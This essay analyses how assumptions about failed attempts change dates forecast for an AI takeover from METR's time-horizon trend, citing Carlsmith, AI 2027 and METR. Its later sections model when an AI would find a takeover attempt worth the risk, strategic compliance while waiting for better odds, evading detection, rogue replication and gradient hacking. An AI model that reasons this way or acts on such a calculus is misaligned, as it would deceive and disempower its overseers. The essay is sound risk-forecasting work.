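# How Assumptions About Failed Attempts Change the Forecast Date of an AI Takeover

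## What a dated takeover forecast is made of

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against human wishes, and humans cannot take it back. This has never happened, so forecasters must reason from something measurable today. Some use the length of the tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer by themselves) can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. They choose a task length to represent a takeover and calculate when agents will reach it if that growth continues.

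The same trend can give takeover dates years apart, depending only on what a forecaster assumes would happen after a failed attempt. Two forecasters might agree on the growth rate and on how much work a takeover would involve, and both ask when an AI would have a nine-in-ten chance of eventually succeeding. The first believes that humans would stop the AI for good after one failure, so it must reach nine in ten on its first attempt. The second believes that a failure would barely set the AI back, so it could keep trying and would need a far lower chance of success per attempt. Agents can complete work of a given length some of the time long before they can complete it nearly every time, so the second forecaster's date comes earlier.

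### Takeover, and the date it becomes feasible

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines takeover in much the same way, as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. Bales distinguishes this from a group of humans using AI to seize power for themselves, and from AI making the world too complex for humans to understand and steer. Neither counts as takeover here. He also separates several senses of "disempowerment". The closest to the definition above is what he calls disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humans might survive that, perhaps even comfortably, so forecasting a takeover by some date does not mean forecasting extinction by then.

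Policy documents more often use the broader term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it both to AI systems actively undermining human control and to humans passively ceding it. Humans can therefore lose control without any AI trying to gain it, for instance when many automated systems react to one another faster than their overseers can step in. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that much of the literature discusses loss of control at length without first establishing what control is. Their working definition ties control to the "setting and getting of goals".

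The definitions also differ on whether loss of control is permanent. The Singapore document refers to "no clear path to regaining control", but *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A date taken from this literature may therefore be too early for a takeover, because an incident that humans can reverse within a month requires a much less capable AI and could happen much earlier.

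Even once takeover is defined, its date could mean the date it becomes feasible, the date an AI attempts it, or the date it succeeds. Extending the trend in task length can give only the first. The feasibility date is the date from which an AI that tried to take over would have a stated chance of success, and it means little unless the forecast gives that chance, such as 50% or 95%.

The attempt date depends on whether any AI wants to take over and judges the moment right, which may never happen. An AI that overrates itself, or that expects its developer to replace it soon, could try well before it is likely to succeed. Success would follow the first attempt by however long the plan takes to carry out, or longer if the AI needs several attempts. An early attempt might succeed by luck, and the takeover would then come before its feasibility date.

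Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once some catalyst appears. The catalyst could be misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or a plain malfunction. A feasibility date roughly marks the start of such a state, and the day may pass without any visible event. The match is rough because the trend in task length tracks capability but not how much access and permission people have given AI systems. A forecaster who uses the trend alone assumes that access will not be the bottleneck.

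### The time horizon and its doubling time

These forecasts are based on the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, writing a script that converts data between formats takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run far faster takes eight hours. The researchers then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human working time. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

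An agent that nearly always fixes the nine-minute bug, completes tasks like the 56-minute script about half the time, and almost never manages the eight-hour job has a 50% time horizon of about an hour. If the agent wrote the script in ten minutes, its horizon would still be an hour, because the horizon measures how long the tasks take humans. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. People misread the measure so often that the first clarification in METR's note on its limits (2026) is that the horizon is "not the length of time AIs can work independently". It also doesn't measure how long a takeover would take. A plan that requires a thousand hours of skilled human labour might take an AI much less calendar time, or more if it has to wait for factories and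 shipments.

METR's convention also treats a task as long only if it can't be split into short, independent pieces. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share the work. Debugging a complex system is a long task when each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A takeover plan that could be split into independent pieces would therefore count as shorter than its total hours suggest.

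The doubling time, D, is the time in which the best 50% horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and growth has since been quicker. With a horizon of one hour and a doubling time of six months (round numbers, for ease), the best agents would reach four hours after a year, sixteen after two years and 64 after three. In general, the wait until the horizon reaches a required length H is

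wait = D × log₂(H / h).

In every such forecast, the wait depends on the logarithm of the required horizon, so multiplying by four adds two doublings to the wait, whether the horizon was originally an hour or a month. An assumption about failure multiplies the required horizon by some factor, which shifts the date by a number of months that depends only on that factor and the trend's doubling time.

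### What can follow a failed attempt

A fatal failure is one that ends all further attempts, whether or not anyone dies. For example, a burglar fails fatally if he sets off an alarm, the police catch him, and he spends the rest of his life in prison.

In a recoverable failure, humans notice the AI's attempt, but the AI, or others with its aims, can try again against better-prepared humans. Similarly, a burglar who runs when the dog barks can come back or send a cousin, though the family now knows that someone is after the silver and fits better locks. Further attempts by others are a bigger concern with AI than with burglars, because deleting one misbehaving system does little if copies of it are running elsewhere or if the next model has the same aims.

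A failed attempt may also go unobserved, as when a burglar finds the back door bolted and leaves without anyone knowing. The AI can then try again, and humans have learned nothing from the failure.

Let d be the probability that humans notice a failed takeover attempt and respond with measures that end all further attempts. Assuming that every failure is fatal means setting d = 1. Recoverable and unobserved failures both allow further attempts, so d alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in their effect on the next attempt, which is harder after a recoverable failure because humans have strengthened their defenses. A forecaster who sets d low and gives every later attempt the same odds as the first is implicitly assuming that failures go unobserved, or that humans notice them and do nothing useful.

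Writing on AI incidents uses "recoverable" to describe humanity's recovery from an AI's partial success. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", following the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). From here on, as in the burglar's case, the word refers instead to the AI's recovery from its own failed attempt, unless the text says otherwise.

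Humanity and the AI can both recover from the same failed attempt. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts an incident, from neutralising the threat, which removes its source, and he warns that lifting containment without neutralisation restores the original danger. Humans might regain control of their networks, for example, while the AI has left dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart once the emergency measures end. If humans instead shut down power and computing on a vast scale and destroy every copy, the AI cannot recover, however long humanity takes to rebuild.

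### Five choices that lead to a date

A dated forecast needs five inputs, and each one passes something to the next.

1. The plan length, T, is the human working time that the takeover plan would take. It fixes how long a task the AI has to complete.
2. The overall success chance, Q, is how likely the AI must be to succeed in the end, counting every attempt it gets, before the forecaster will call takeover feasible.
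3. The chance that a failure is final, d, turns Q into p, the success chance that the AI needs on a single attempt. If every failure is final, p equals Q. If the AI can expect further attempts, p can be lower, and a short formula for repeated attempts says by how much.
4. The success curve gives an agent's success rate for each task length. Given T and p, it yields the 50% horizon that the AI must have. A p above one half calls for a horizon longer than the plan itself, and a p below one half for a shorter one.
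5. The trend, meaning today's best horizon, its doubling time and any expected change in that doubling time, turns the required horizon into a date.

A harmless task can illustrate the calculation. A company asks when an AI agent could move its accounts to a new database with an 80% chance of eventual success (Q). The move would take a skilled engineer 32 hours (T). Suppose that today's best agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and that this horizon doubles every six months. Suppose also that the company has no backup, so a botched move would destroy the accounts and rule out a second try. The agent then needs an 80% chance of success on its first attempt. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of their 50% horizon, so the company needs an agent with a 50% horizon of about 160 hours. That is sixteen times today's horizon, which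 would take four doublings, or two years.

If the company has a backup and the agent can try up to three times, a 50% chance of success per try is more than enough, because three independent tries then produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. The required horizon falls from 160 hours to 32, and the wait falls by fourteen months to about ten, even though the job, the standard of success and the trend haven't changed.

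That result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. METR's tracker describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the database job is one of the tasks that the agent always fails, a third try won't help. The same doubt applies to any takeover forecast that counts on retries, because retrying helps only if the plan failed through bad luck rather than because of something the AI cannot do.

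### Two meanings of "percentile"

A dated takeover forecast contains two kinds of percentage that readers can easily confuse. One is the success rate the AI must reach, and the other is a percentile that describes the forecaster's own uncertainty about the date.

Kwa and colleagues use 80% both for an agent's success rate and for their confidence in a forecast date. Their 80% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes four times out of five. They also give an 80% confidence interval, about two years wide, for the date when the 50% horizon passes one month of human work, which they count as 167 hours. The agent's success rate would be the same even if the forecaster knew the future perfectly, whereas the confidence interval reflects limited data and would narrow with more.

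"The 90% date for takeover" can mean the date from which an AI would have a 90% chance of success, or the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure that an AI would have some other chance of success, perhaps 50%. Both readings give a later date than a plain "50% date", so confusion between them is easy to miss. A complete statement gives both figures, as in "the forecaster's median date for a 90% chance of success". Even then, the quoted uncertainty may be too small. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty is about future changes in the trend and whether results on test tasks carry over to real work, and that their interval leaves out both.

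## Choosing the plan that stands for takeover

No one has timed a person carrying out a takeover, so the plan length T can't be measured. Forecasters instead use a stand-in, a task whose length they can estimate and which seems about as hard as a takeover, or at least a necessary step towards one. Published stand-ins range from eight hours to three years of skilled work. Most of the people who proposed them were asking a different question, such as when AI agents would become economically valuable or when developers should start to worry, and few say what they think would happen after a failed attempt.

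### A month of work, or a week

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and gave two reasons for choosing that length. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would necessarily surpass humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees start to be worth their pay, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background of a job as they do.

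Neither reason has anything to do with seizing power. On harm, the paper says only that its authors can't rule out that a system capable of month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, could transform society, potentially with the ability to do catastrophic harm. That is a much weaker claim than an estimate that a takeover would take a month. The paper also notes that its forecast is for a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is narrower than Ngo's all-round "1-month AGI".

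The paper's forecasts are now out of date. Its introduction predicts a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, its discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030, and its central estimate is mid-2029. The paper also gives 2027 or even late 2026 as possible dates if growth continued at the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, but with little confidence, because that trend rested on seven models.

The mid-2029 forecast was not a forecast of takeover, so it includes no assumption about failed takeovers. Anyone who uses its date for that purpose implicitly adds one. A 50% horizon of 167 hours means the AI has even odds of succeeding in a single month-long attempt. The date therefore suits a forecaster who would call takeover feasible at even odds and assumes that any failure is final. It also suits a forecaster who requires better odds but assumes the AI can try again after failing.

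TakeOverBench, a website launched in January 2026 by the campaign group PauseAI and the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, provides a shorter stand-in. According to *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026), the site starts from nine dangerous capabilities listed in a 2023 paper, including cyber-offence, deception, political strategy, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (an AI spreading copies of itself). It describes four takeover scenarios, tracks the capabilities each would require, and plots leading models' scores on relevant benchmarks where data exist. One of those benchmarks is METR's time horizon. At launch, a model had to succeed half the time at eight-hour tasks to score 100% on it.

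Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's paper, objected in the comments below the announcement that METR did not think eight hours was enough autonomy for takeover and that its "working lower bound" was 40 hours. He softened this when another reader asked whether METR really had an official view. He said it might be more accurate to call 40 hours an initial guess at a warning threshold for rogue replication, in which AI systems keep themselves running independently of humans, and for a tenfold speed-up of AI research. He didn't know the exact reasoning behind the number, but he said that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. An AI that managed something equivalent with a 40-hour horizon, while continuously evading detection, would have to exploit advantages that humans lack and overcome many of its present weaknesses, such as poor performance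 against adversaries.

A week later the site moved its 100% mark to 40 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, that change alone makes the plot reach 100% sixteen months later. Otto had meanwhile told another commenter that 100% does not really mean a takeover, because nobody knows what level of capability would make one possible. The 40-hour figure is best read as the horizon below which METR would not yet expect certain dangerous steps.

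METR had explained the reasoning behind such floors in late 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes. METR treats rogue replication and the tenfold speed-up as precursors of takeover, and thinks the overall risk is probably low while AI systems can do neither. An aggressive extrapolation of OpenAI's progress gave a horizon of at most 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR judged that either precursor would need at least 20 hours. Agents had done worse in messy surroundings than on tests. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. An AI trying to replicate would also have to get past law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams. METR allowed that there might be other routes to takeover, such as AI systems quietly sabotaging work at the companies developing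 them, and the 20-hour judgement doesn't cover those.

None of these thresholds comes with a stated assumption about failure. A failed benchmark run has no consequences for the agent, so a TakeOverBench score shows how often an agent succeeds but not how many attempts it would get outside the test. METR's account of replication includes opponents who would shut the AI down if they found it, but METR doesn't estimate how often they would do so permanently. Treating the date an AI reaches the 40-hour threshold as the date a takeover has even odds of success implicitly assumes a single attempt.

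### An estimate with repeated attempts

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the economics of autonomous agents calculates how much repeated attempts help. Its author estimates when an agent could complete a 160-hour plan, about a month of work. The calculation starts from a horizon of five hours in February 2026, doubles it every seven months, and uses a Weibull curve, on which an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. A single attempt at the plan passes a 10% chance of success in July 2027, 25% in March 2028 and 50% in January 2029. The author considers the ability to follow a month-long plan the most important milestone for existential risk, since an agent with that ability could gather resources and resist oversight, but the post contains no plan for a takeover.

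The repeated attempts belong to a more modest project. An agent, paired with another AI that checks its work, tries to set itself up as a freelance business with a web presence, a way to take payments and a supply of clients. The author counts this as a 160-hour plan too. By November 2027, when the horizon on this trend is 40 hours, one attempt succeeds about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

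1 − (1 − 0.161)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83.

On the same curve and trend, an agent with only one attempt would not reach 83% until about the summer of 2030, more than two and a half years later than an agent with ten attempts.

Here the author makes the failure assumption explicit by saying that nothing prevents multiple attempts. That is reasonable for a business, because a freelancer whose website attracts no clients can put up another without raising any alarm. To apply the 83% to takeover, a forecaster must believe that ten failed bids for power would also raise no alarm, and that the attempts are independent.

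Another option is to split the month-long plan into ten 16-hour pieces and give each to a fresh agent. With a 40-hour horizon, each agent succeeds about 69% of the time, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6%, compared with 16% for one agent attempting the whole plan. If failed pieces can be redone, however, the split plan almost certainly succeeds, after about 230 hours of work instead of 160. So a forecaster choosing T has to consider what happens when a step fails. A long plan is barely harder than its longest step if the AI can redo each step in private until it works, but the length of the whole plan matters if any mistake would expose the scheme.

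These figures come from one author, and their starting point soon looked too low. METR's tracker put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. It put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more, which the post's trend would have reached only in early 2027. That also exceeded METR's deliberately aggressive limit for April of 13 hours and 25 minutes, which covered only OpenAI's models. Starting from 12 hours and changing nothing else in the post brings each date forward by almost nine months, so a single attempt at the 160-hour plan would reach even odds around April 2028. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it is hard to say how much further ahead of the post's trend the best agents were.

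### Forecasts that date something else

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is probably the best-known story with a takeover date. AI agents automate coding and then AI research in 2027, each generation builds a more capable one, and in one of the possible endings the AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* recounts. Humans lose control before the killing, because the AI has already outwitted the world's leaders by then. Takeover becomes feasible earlier still, since the AI waits before it acts. Waiting for better odds makes sense for an AI that would lose a great deal by failing, and to that extent the story rests on the unstated assumption that failure is close to fatal.

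The scenario describes one path and gives no range of dates for takeover, so mid-2030 is also not its authors' median for anything. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as they could make it at that level of detail, and he acknowledged that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

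Since then the same group, the AI Futures Project, has mostly forecast dates for steps in the automation of AI development. One later update put superintelligence at 2034 but, the Irish Examiner noted, gave no estimate of when AI might destroy humanity. The step the group has linked most closely to METR's trend is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years of human work to one, meaning that the AI would complete year-long tasks four times out of five. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A working year is about 2,000 hours, twelve times the month that Kwa and colleagues chose.

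A company could have an automated coder without a takeover, because the coder might not seek power or might have no access to anything beyond the company's code. An AI might also take over without being able to replace every programmer, for example if its plan relied on persuasion. The automated coder milestone matters to takeover dates mainly because automated programmers could speed up the development of more capable AI and so steepen the trend. The milestone also involves no assumption about failed takeovers. Its 80% requirement reflects how many failed coding jobs an employer will tolerate, since the company can rerun a failed job or ask someone to fix it.

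The group has lost some faith in the link. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. Any horizon set for seizing and keeping control of a civilisation must be even less certain, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and full-time forecasters still can't say which horizon would replace a programmer.

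By November the group had changed its dates again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responds to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps four-fifths of the current acceleration due to AI itself. If that is right, the group calculates, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. All of the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without any AI. This is also a date for automated research, which the forecasters can give without a view about failed takeovers.

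*Quickly, There's No Time*, published the same month by Zvi Mowshowitz, does mention takeover. It reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, or between about May and November 2027. Mowshowitz himself thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass a point of no return during 2027. In summarizing Christiano's view, he gives no probability of success within that window and doesn't say what would follow a failed attempt. "Potential takeover" could mean a small chance of success on one attempt or a good chance over many, and on any given trend the dates for those two might be years apart.

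### Starting a takeover and holding on to it

Mowshowitz's "point of no return" is a better guide to where the plan ends. A takeover is irreversible by definition, so T must run from the plan's first step until humans can no longer undo the result.

This rules out plans that end once an AI has escaped or can survive on its own. Suppose an agent copies itself to rented servers and starts a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This work might take a skilled person a few days. But the developer could find and delete the copies, or the hosting company could close the account when the bill goes unpaid, so the plan also has to include raising money, spreading further and surviving the search. METR's definition of rogue replication already requires an AI to acquire resources, maintain them and evade shutdown. An AI that did all this would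 still be far from governing a country.

How long the AI's plan must run depends largely on what the AI still needs from people. AI systems run on electricity and chips, and humans operate the power stations, mines and factories that supply them. An AI that drove those people away would last only until its hardware wore out. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone for the end of this dependence, an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly reach it within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee) that this might never happen. They disagree about humanoid robots and tacit knowledge, among other things, and METR's software tasks measure neither. If the plan must run until AI is self-sufficient, a date forecast from the horizon trend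 alone may be too early by however long it takes to build the robots and factories.

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, uses an even later end point, "AI production supremacy". It defines this as the point at which removing humans would increase the output of the whole industry that makes and runs AI, including power plants and chip factories. By then every country would depend on an entirely automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. This is the one forecast for which the assumption about what follows a failed attempt hardly matters, because an attempt would be nearly certain to succeed.

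But an AI needn't wait that long. It could keep the power stations staffed by paying, deceiving or threatening people, as human rulers have done with populations far larger than their armies. The plan would then end once people could no longer organise resistance, which could be years before the first robot-run chip factory. Either end point is defensible, but they give different values of T, so a forecast that doesn't specify its end point can't be compared with another.

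There is also a reason to think that holding on adds less to T than it seems to. Because METR counts separable work as only one piece long, an AI that merely had to guard a gate for a thousand nights would not need a thousand-night horizon. It would need to be extremely reliable. If it gets through each night with a probability of 99.9%, its chance of getting through all thousand is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

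But humans trying to regain control wouldn't behave the same way every night. They would study what had failed and try something else, and the AI would have to plan its response based on everything they had already tried. Responding in this way is connected work, so it does lengthen T.

The AI might also improve while it keeps itself running. According to the forum post on agent economics, a self-supporting agent could buy access to better models as companies release them. An AI with a one-week horizon might then sensibly begin a plan that takes a year, provided the early stages only require it to stay hidden and solvent. Comparing today's horizon with the whole of T would ignore this improvement and give too late a date.

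### What a longer plan does to the date

Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve in which an agent's chance of success depends on the ratio between its horizon and the length of the task. Doubling the task length T therefore doubles the horizon H that the AI needs for any required success rate, which lengthens the wait by exactly one horizon doubling time.

The table applies this to the lengths discussed above, with the 40-hour plan as the reference. It uses two doubling times because METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mentions both a long-run figure of seven months and a more recent one of four. Every row assumes the same required success rate, so the last two rows use the length from Kokotajlo's requirement but not his stricter 80% success rate.

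| Plan length (T) | Where the length comes from | Doublings from 40 hours | Shift if D is 7 months | Shift if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | TakeOverBench at launch | −2.3 | 16 months earlier | 9 months earlier |
| 40 hours | METR's warning threshold, as Kwa described it | 0 | none | none |
| 167 hours | Kwa and colleagues' month | 2.1 | 14 months later | 8 months later |
| 2,000 hours | Kokotajlo's revised requirement for an automated coder | 5.6 | 40 months later | 23 months later |
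| 6,000 hours | His earlier requirement | 7.2 | 51 months later | 29 months later |

The date depends on the logarithm of T, so even a large uncertainty about T shifts it relatively little. If a forecaster can't decide between a week and a month of work, T is uncertain by a factor of four, which moves the date by little more than a year on the slower trend and eight months on the faster one. The forum post's dates follow the same rule. Its three-month plan reaches even odds in December 2029, eleven months after the one-month plan, because tripling the length adds about 1.6 doublings of seven months each.

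Leaving out the holding phase is a bigger mistake. Suppose a forecaster allows 40 hours for a breakout, then realises that the AI would have to fend off human countermeasures for a further 2,000 hours of connected work. T grows about fiftyfold, and the forecast date moves later by more than three years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by nearly two years if it doubles every four.

The rule assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that the success curve keeps its shape for tasks much longer than any in the test. The longest tasks in the original suite took people about 30 hours. A working month is more than five times that, and a working year is more than sixty times. For most of the table, then, nobody has checked whether success still depends only on the ratio.

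## Setting the chance of success that counts as feasible

To turn a plan length into a date, the forecaster must also choose a chance of success. If the curve in the forum post on agent economics is extended, the chance of completing the 160-hour plan in one attempt reaches 90% in about spring 2031. That is nearly four years after the post's date for a 10% chance, for the same plan and trend.

A forecaster can choose a threshold chance of success based on how the forecast date will be used, or work out the chance of success at which an AI would find an attempt worth making.

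### Picking a figure to suit the purpose

A low threshold, such as a 10% chance of success, suits a forecast meant as a warning. A one-in-ten chance that a takeover attempt succeeds is too high to accept, and defences take time to build, so a government that wants them ready should plan around the 10% date or an earlier one. But nine in ten attempts at that point would fail, so someone who reads the 10% date as the time when takeover would probably work will expect it far too soon.

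A 50% chance of success is the right threshold for a central estimate. It is also the easiest to calculate, because with a single attempt the required 50% horizon equals the plan length. But few decisions depend on the date when the chance reaches 50%. A safety team would want to act well before that date, and a cautious AI might wait until well after it.

A threshold of 90% or more suits the claim that takeover would be easy, which some well-known arguments depend on. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) reconstructs the classic case for AI risk made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He finds that it depends heavily on the premise that some AIs could take over "very easily, with a very high probability of success" and by many different routes. An AI in that position would need only a slight preference for ruling the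 world, because trying would carry almost no risk. Before the date when an AI's chance of success reaches 90%, anyone making the argument has to consider what the AI would lose by failing. However, 90% is a poor choice as a safety margin, because it treats an AI with an 80% chance of success as not yet able to take over.

All of these figures are values of Q, the overall success chance, and not of the single-attempt chance p.

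### When an attempt is worth the risk to the AI

The alternative is to ask at what odds an AI would choose to try. Let W be the value of a successful takeover by the AI's own standards, L the value of a failed attempt, and C the value of continuing to comply with humans. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. If the AI prefers success to failure, this is more than C when

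p > (C − L) / (W − L).

Only the position of C between L and W matters, so we can set W at 1 and L at 0, which makes the threshold equal to C. An AI that gets little out of compliance, with C = 0.1, gains by trying once its chance of success passes 10%. An AI that already gets most of what it wants by complying, with C = 0.9, needs a chance above 90%. On the forum post's trend, two equally capable AIs could therefore make their first attempts almost four years apart solely because one gets more out of compliance.

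The formula condenses part of Carlsmith's framework, which sets out what must be true before an AI would rationally seek to take over. The AI must be able to plan, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to a plan long enough to finish it. Takeover must be among the options it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI that cares only about delivering a coffee within five minutes has no reason to attempt a takeover that would take a month.

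Even then, the AI's incentives must favour the attempt, and Carlsmith lists five factors that decide this. One is the probability of success, p. The AI's satisfaction with its best peaceful option corresponds to C, its ambition corresponds to W, and its aversion to a failed takeover determines how low L is. The fifth is inhibition, the AI's reluctance to do what the plan requires, such as lying or killing, which makes success worth less. Suppose that C is 0.5 and the AI would normally try if its chance of success were above 50%. If inhibition takes 0.4 off the value of success, W falls to 0.6 and the threshold rises to 83%. If it takes off more than 0.5, the AI would not try even if success were certain.

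Bostrom's example of an AI with the modest goal of making one paperclip shows how much can depend on C. This AI takes over the world so that it can check again and again that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this plan is much less appealing if there is even a 1% chance that humans will shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. In the formula, an AI that is already 99.9% satisfied needs a better than 99.9% chance of success, so 99% is too low.

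Matthew Barnett took the point further in a comment on Carlsmith's post, arguing that a takeover can be "both possible and easy without being rational". An AI could sell its labour, grow rich lawfully and buy a huge number of paperclips. Taking power by force would mean fighting everyone who stood to lose by it, including other AIs. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith's premise of an easy and probable takeover already covers those costs. Barnett answered that he was instead claiming that as takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise can also shrink, so that even a small cost may outweigh it. In the formula, this means that W, after costs, is no higher than C. A rise in p then makes no difference, and a feasibility date can't be used to predict when an AI would act.

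The objection works only if compliance is worth a lot to the AI. A third commenter on Carlsmith's post expected it to be worth almost nothing, because the AI's values would hardly overlap with humanity's and humans could not convincingly promise it a share of the future. We can't settle that dispute with METR's trend, because C depends on what the AI wants and what people offer it. The pessimistic view is also awkward because, if compliance is worth nothing to an AI, the formula implies that it should try even when it would almost certainly fail. Such an AI would have reason to hold back only if it expected better odds later or if failing would be worse for it than obeying.

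### Failures that nobody notices

The formula also shows why it matters whether humans notice a failed attempt. In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith describes an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system to steal $10 million and thinks she has a 50% chance of success. Success means lying, stealing and living abroad under a false name. Failure might mean prison, but it might also mean that the hack doesn't work, nobody finds out, and she returns to work the next morning about as well off as if she had never tried.

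An unobserved failure likewise moves L up towards C. Suppose that every failure humans notice is fatal and worth 0 to the AI, and that an unobserved one returns it to compliance. With d as the chance that a failure is final, L is then (1 − d)C, and with W = 1 the threshold becomes

p > dC / (1 − (1 − d)C).

| Value of compliance (C) | Every failure is final (d = 1) | Half are final (d = 0.5) | One in ten is final (d = 0.1) |
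|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 47% |

If humans never notice a failure, the threshold is zero for every AI in the table, because it loses nothing by trying. For the contented AI in the bottom row, the threshold falls slowly at first. It drops only from 90% to 82% when half the failures go unnoticed, and is still nearly 50% when humans notice one failure in ten. A discontented AI will accept the same odds when humans notice many more of its failures.

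These thresholds are values of p, the chance of success on a single attempt, and they already account for the consequences of failure. A forecaster should apply them directly to the success curve, because lowering them again to reflect the AI's ability to retry would count the same advantage twice.

### Acting now or waiting

An AI may also comply because it is waiting for better odds. Suppose it has a 30% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 40% risk that its developer replaces it in the meantime. If being replaced is as bad for the AI as failing, waiting gives it a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of success, so it does better to wait. If the risk of replacement is 60%, waiting gives it only a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance, so it does better to act now.

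The two options are equal when the risk is 50%. In general, waiting pays as long as the risk of losing the opportunity is below

1 − (p now / p later).

Even an AI that sees no value in obedience may obey for a while, because the prospect of a later takeover attempt gives C some value.

An AI could lose its opportunity if its developer drops the model, either because a competitor has released a better one or because the company has changed direction. It could also lose it if more training changes its aims. Humans would hardly care if one unintelligible goal replaced another, but by the AI's standards this could be a catastrophe. An AI that performs well for strategic reasons might get through training with its aims intact, because they would no longer affect its scores. For the same reason, training would not protect those aims from accidental change. The AI could try to protect them by deliberately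 steering its own training, known as gradient hacking, but this looks very difficult. If AIs become capable of takeover before they learn to protect their aims, the first one with a realistic chance will be in a hurry to act.

Forecasters can derive a success threshold from the risk of replacement. The closer p gets to 100%, the less it can still grow, so at some point further waiting no longer makes up for the risk. On the forum post's curve, with a seven-month doubling time, an AI with an 80% yearly risk of losing its opportunity does best to act when p reaches about 14%. At a 50% yearly risk, it should wait until p reaches 43%, and at 10%, until p reaches 88%. On that trend, p takes 27 months to rise from 43% to 88%, so forecasters who disagree only about how quickly developers replace their models can disagree by more than two years about when an AI would first try. A faster trend makes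 waiting more attractive. If the horizon doubles every four months, the AI with a 50% yearly risk should wait until p reaches 62%.

All this assumes that the AI weighs its options well and knows its own chances. The first AI able to take over might be superhuman at some things and still make odd mistakes at others. If so, some systems would act too soon and others would wait too long. An AI with even a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity may have to be good at reasoning about the world, but training might never have tested how well it trades off its present aims against those of its future self. An AI could also misjudge its odds and act when its real chance is 20%, even though it meant to wait for 50%.

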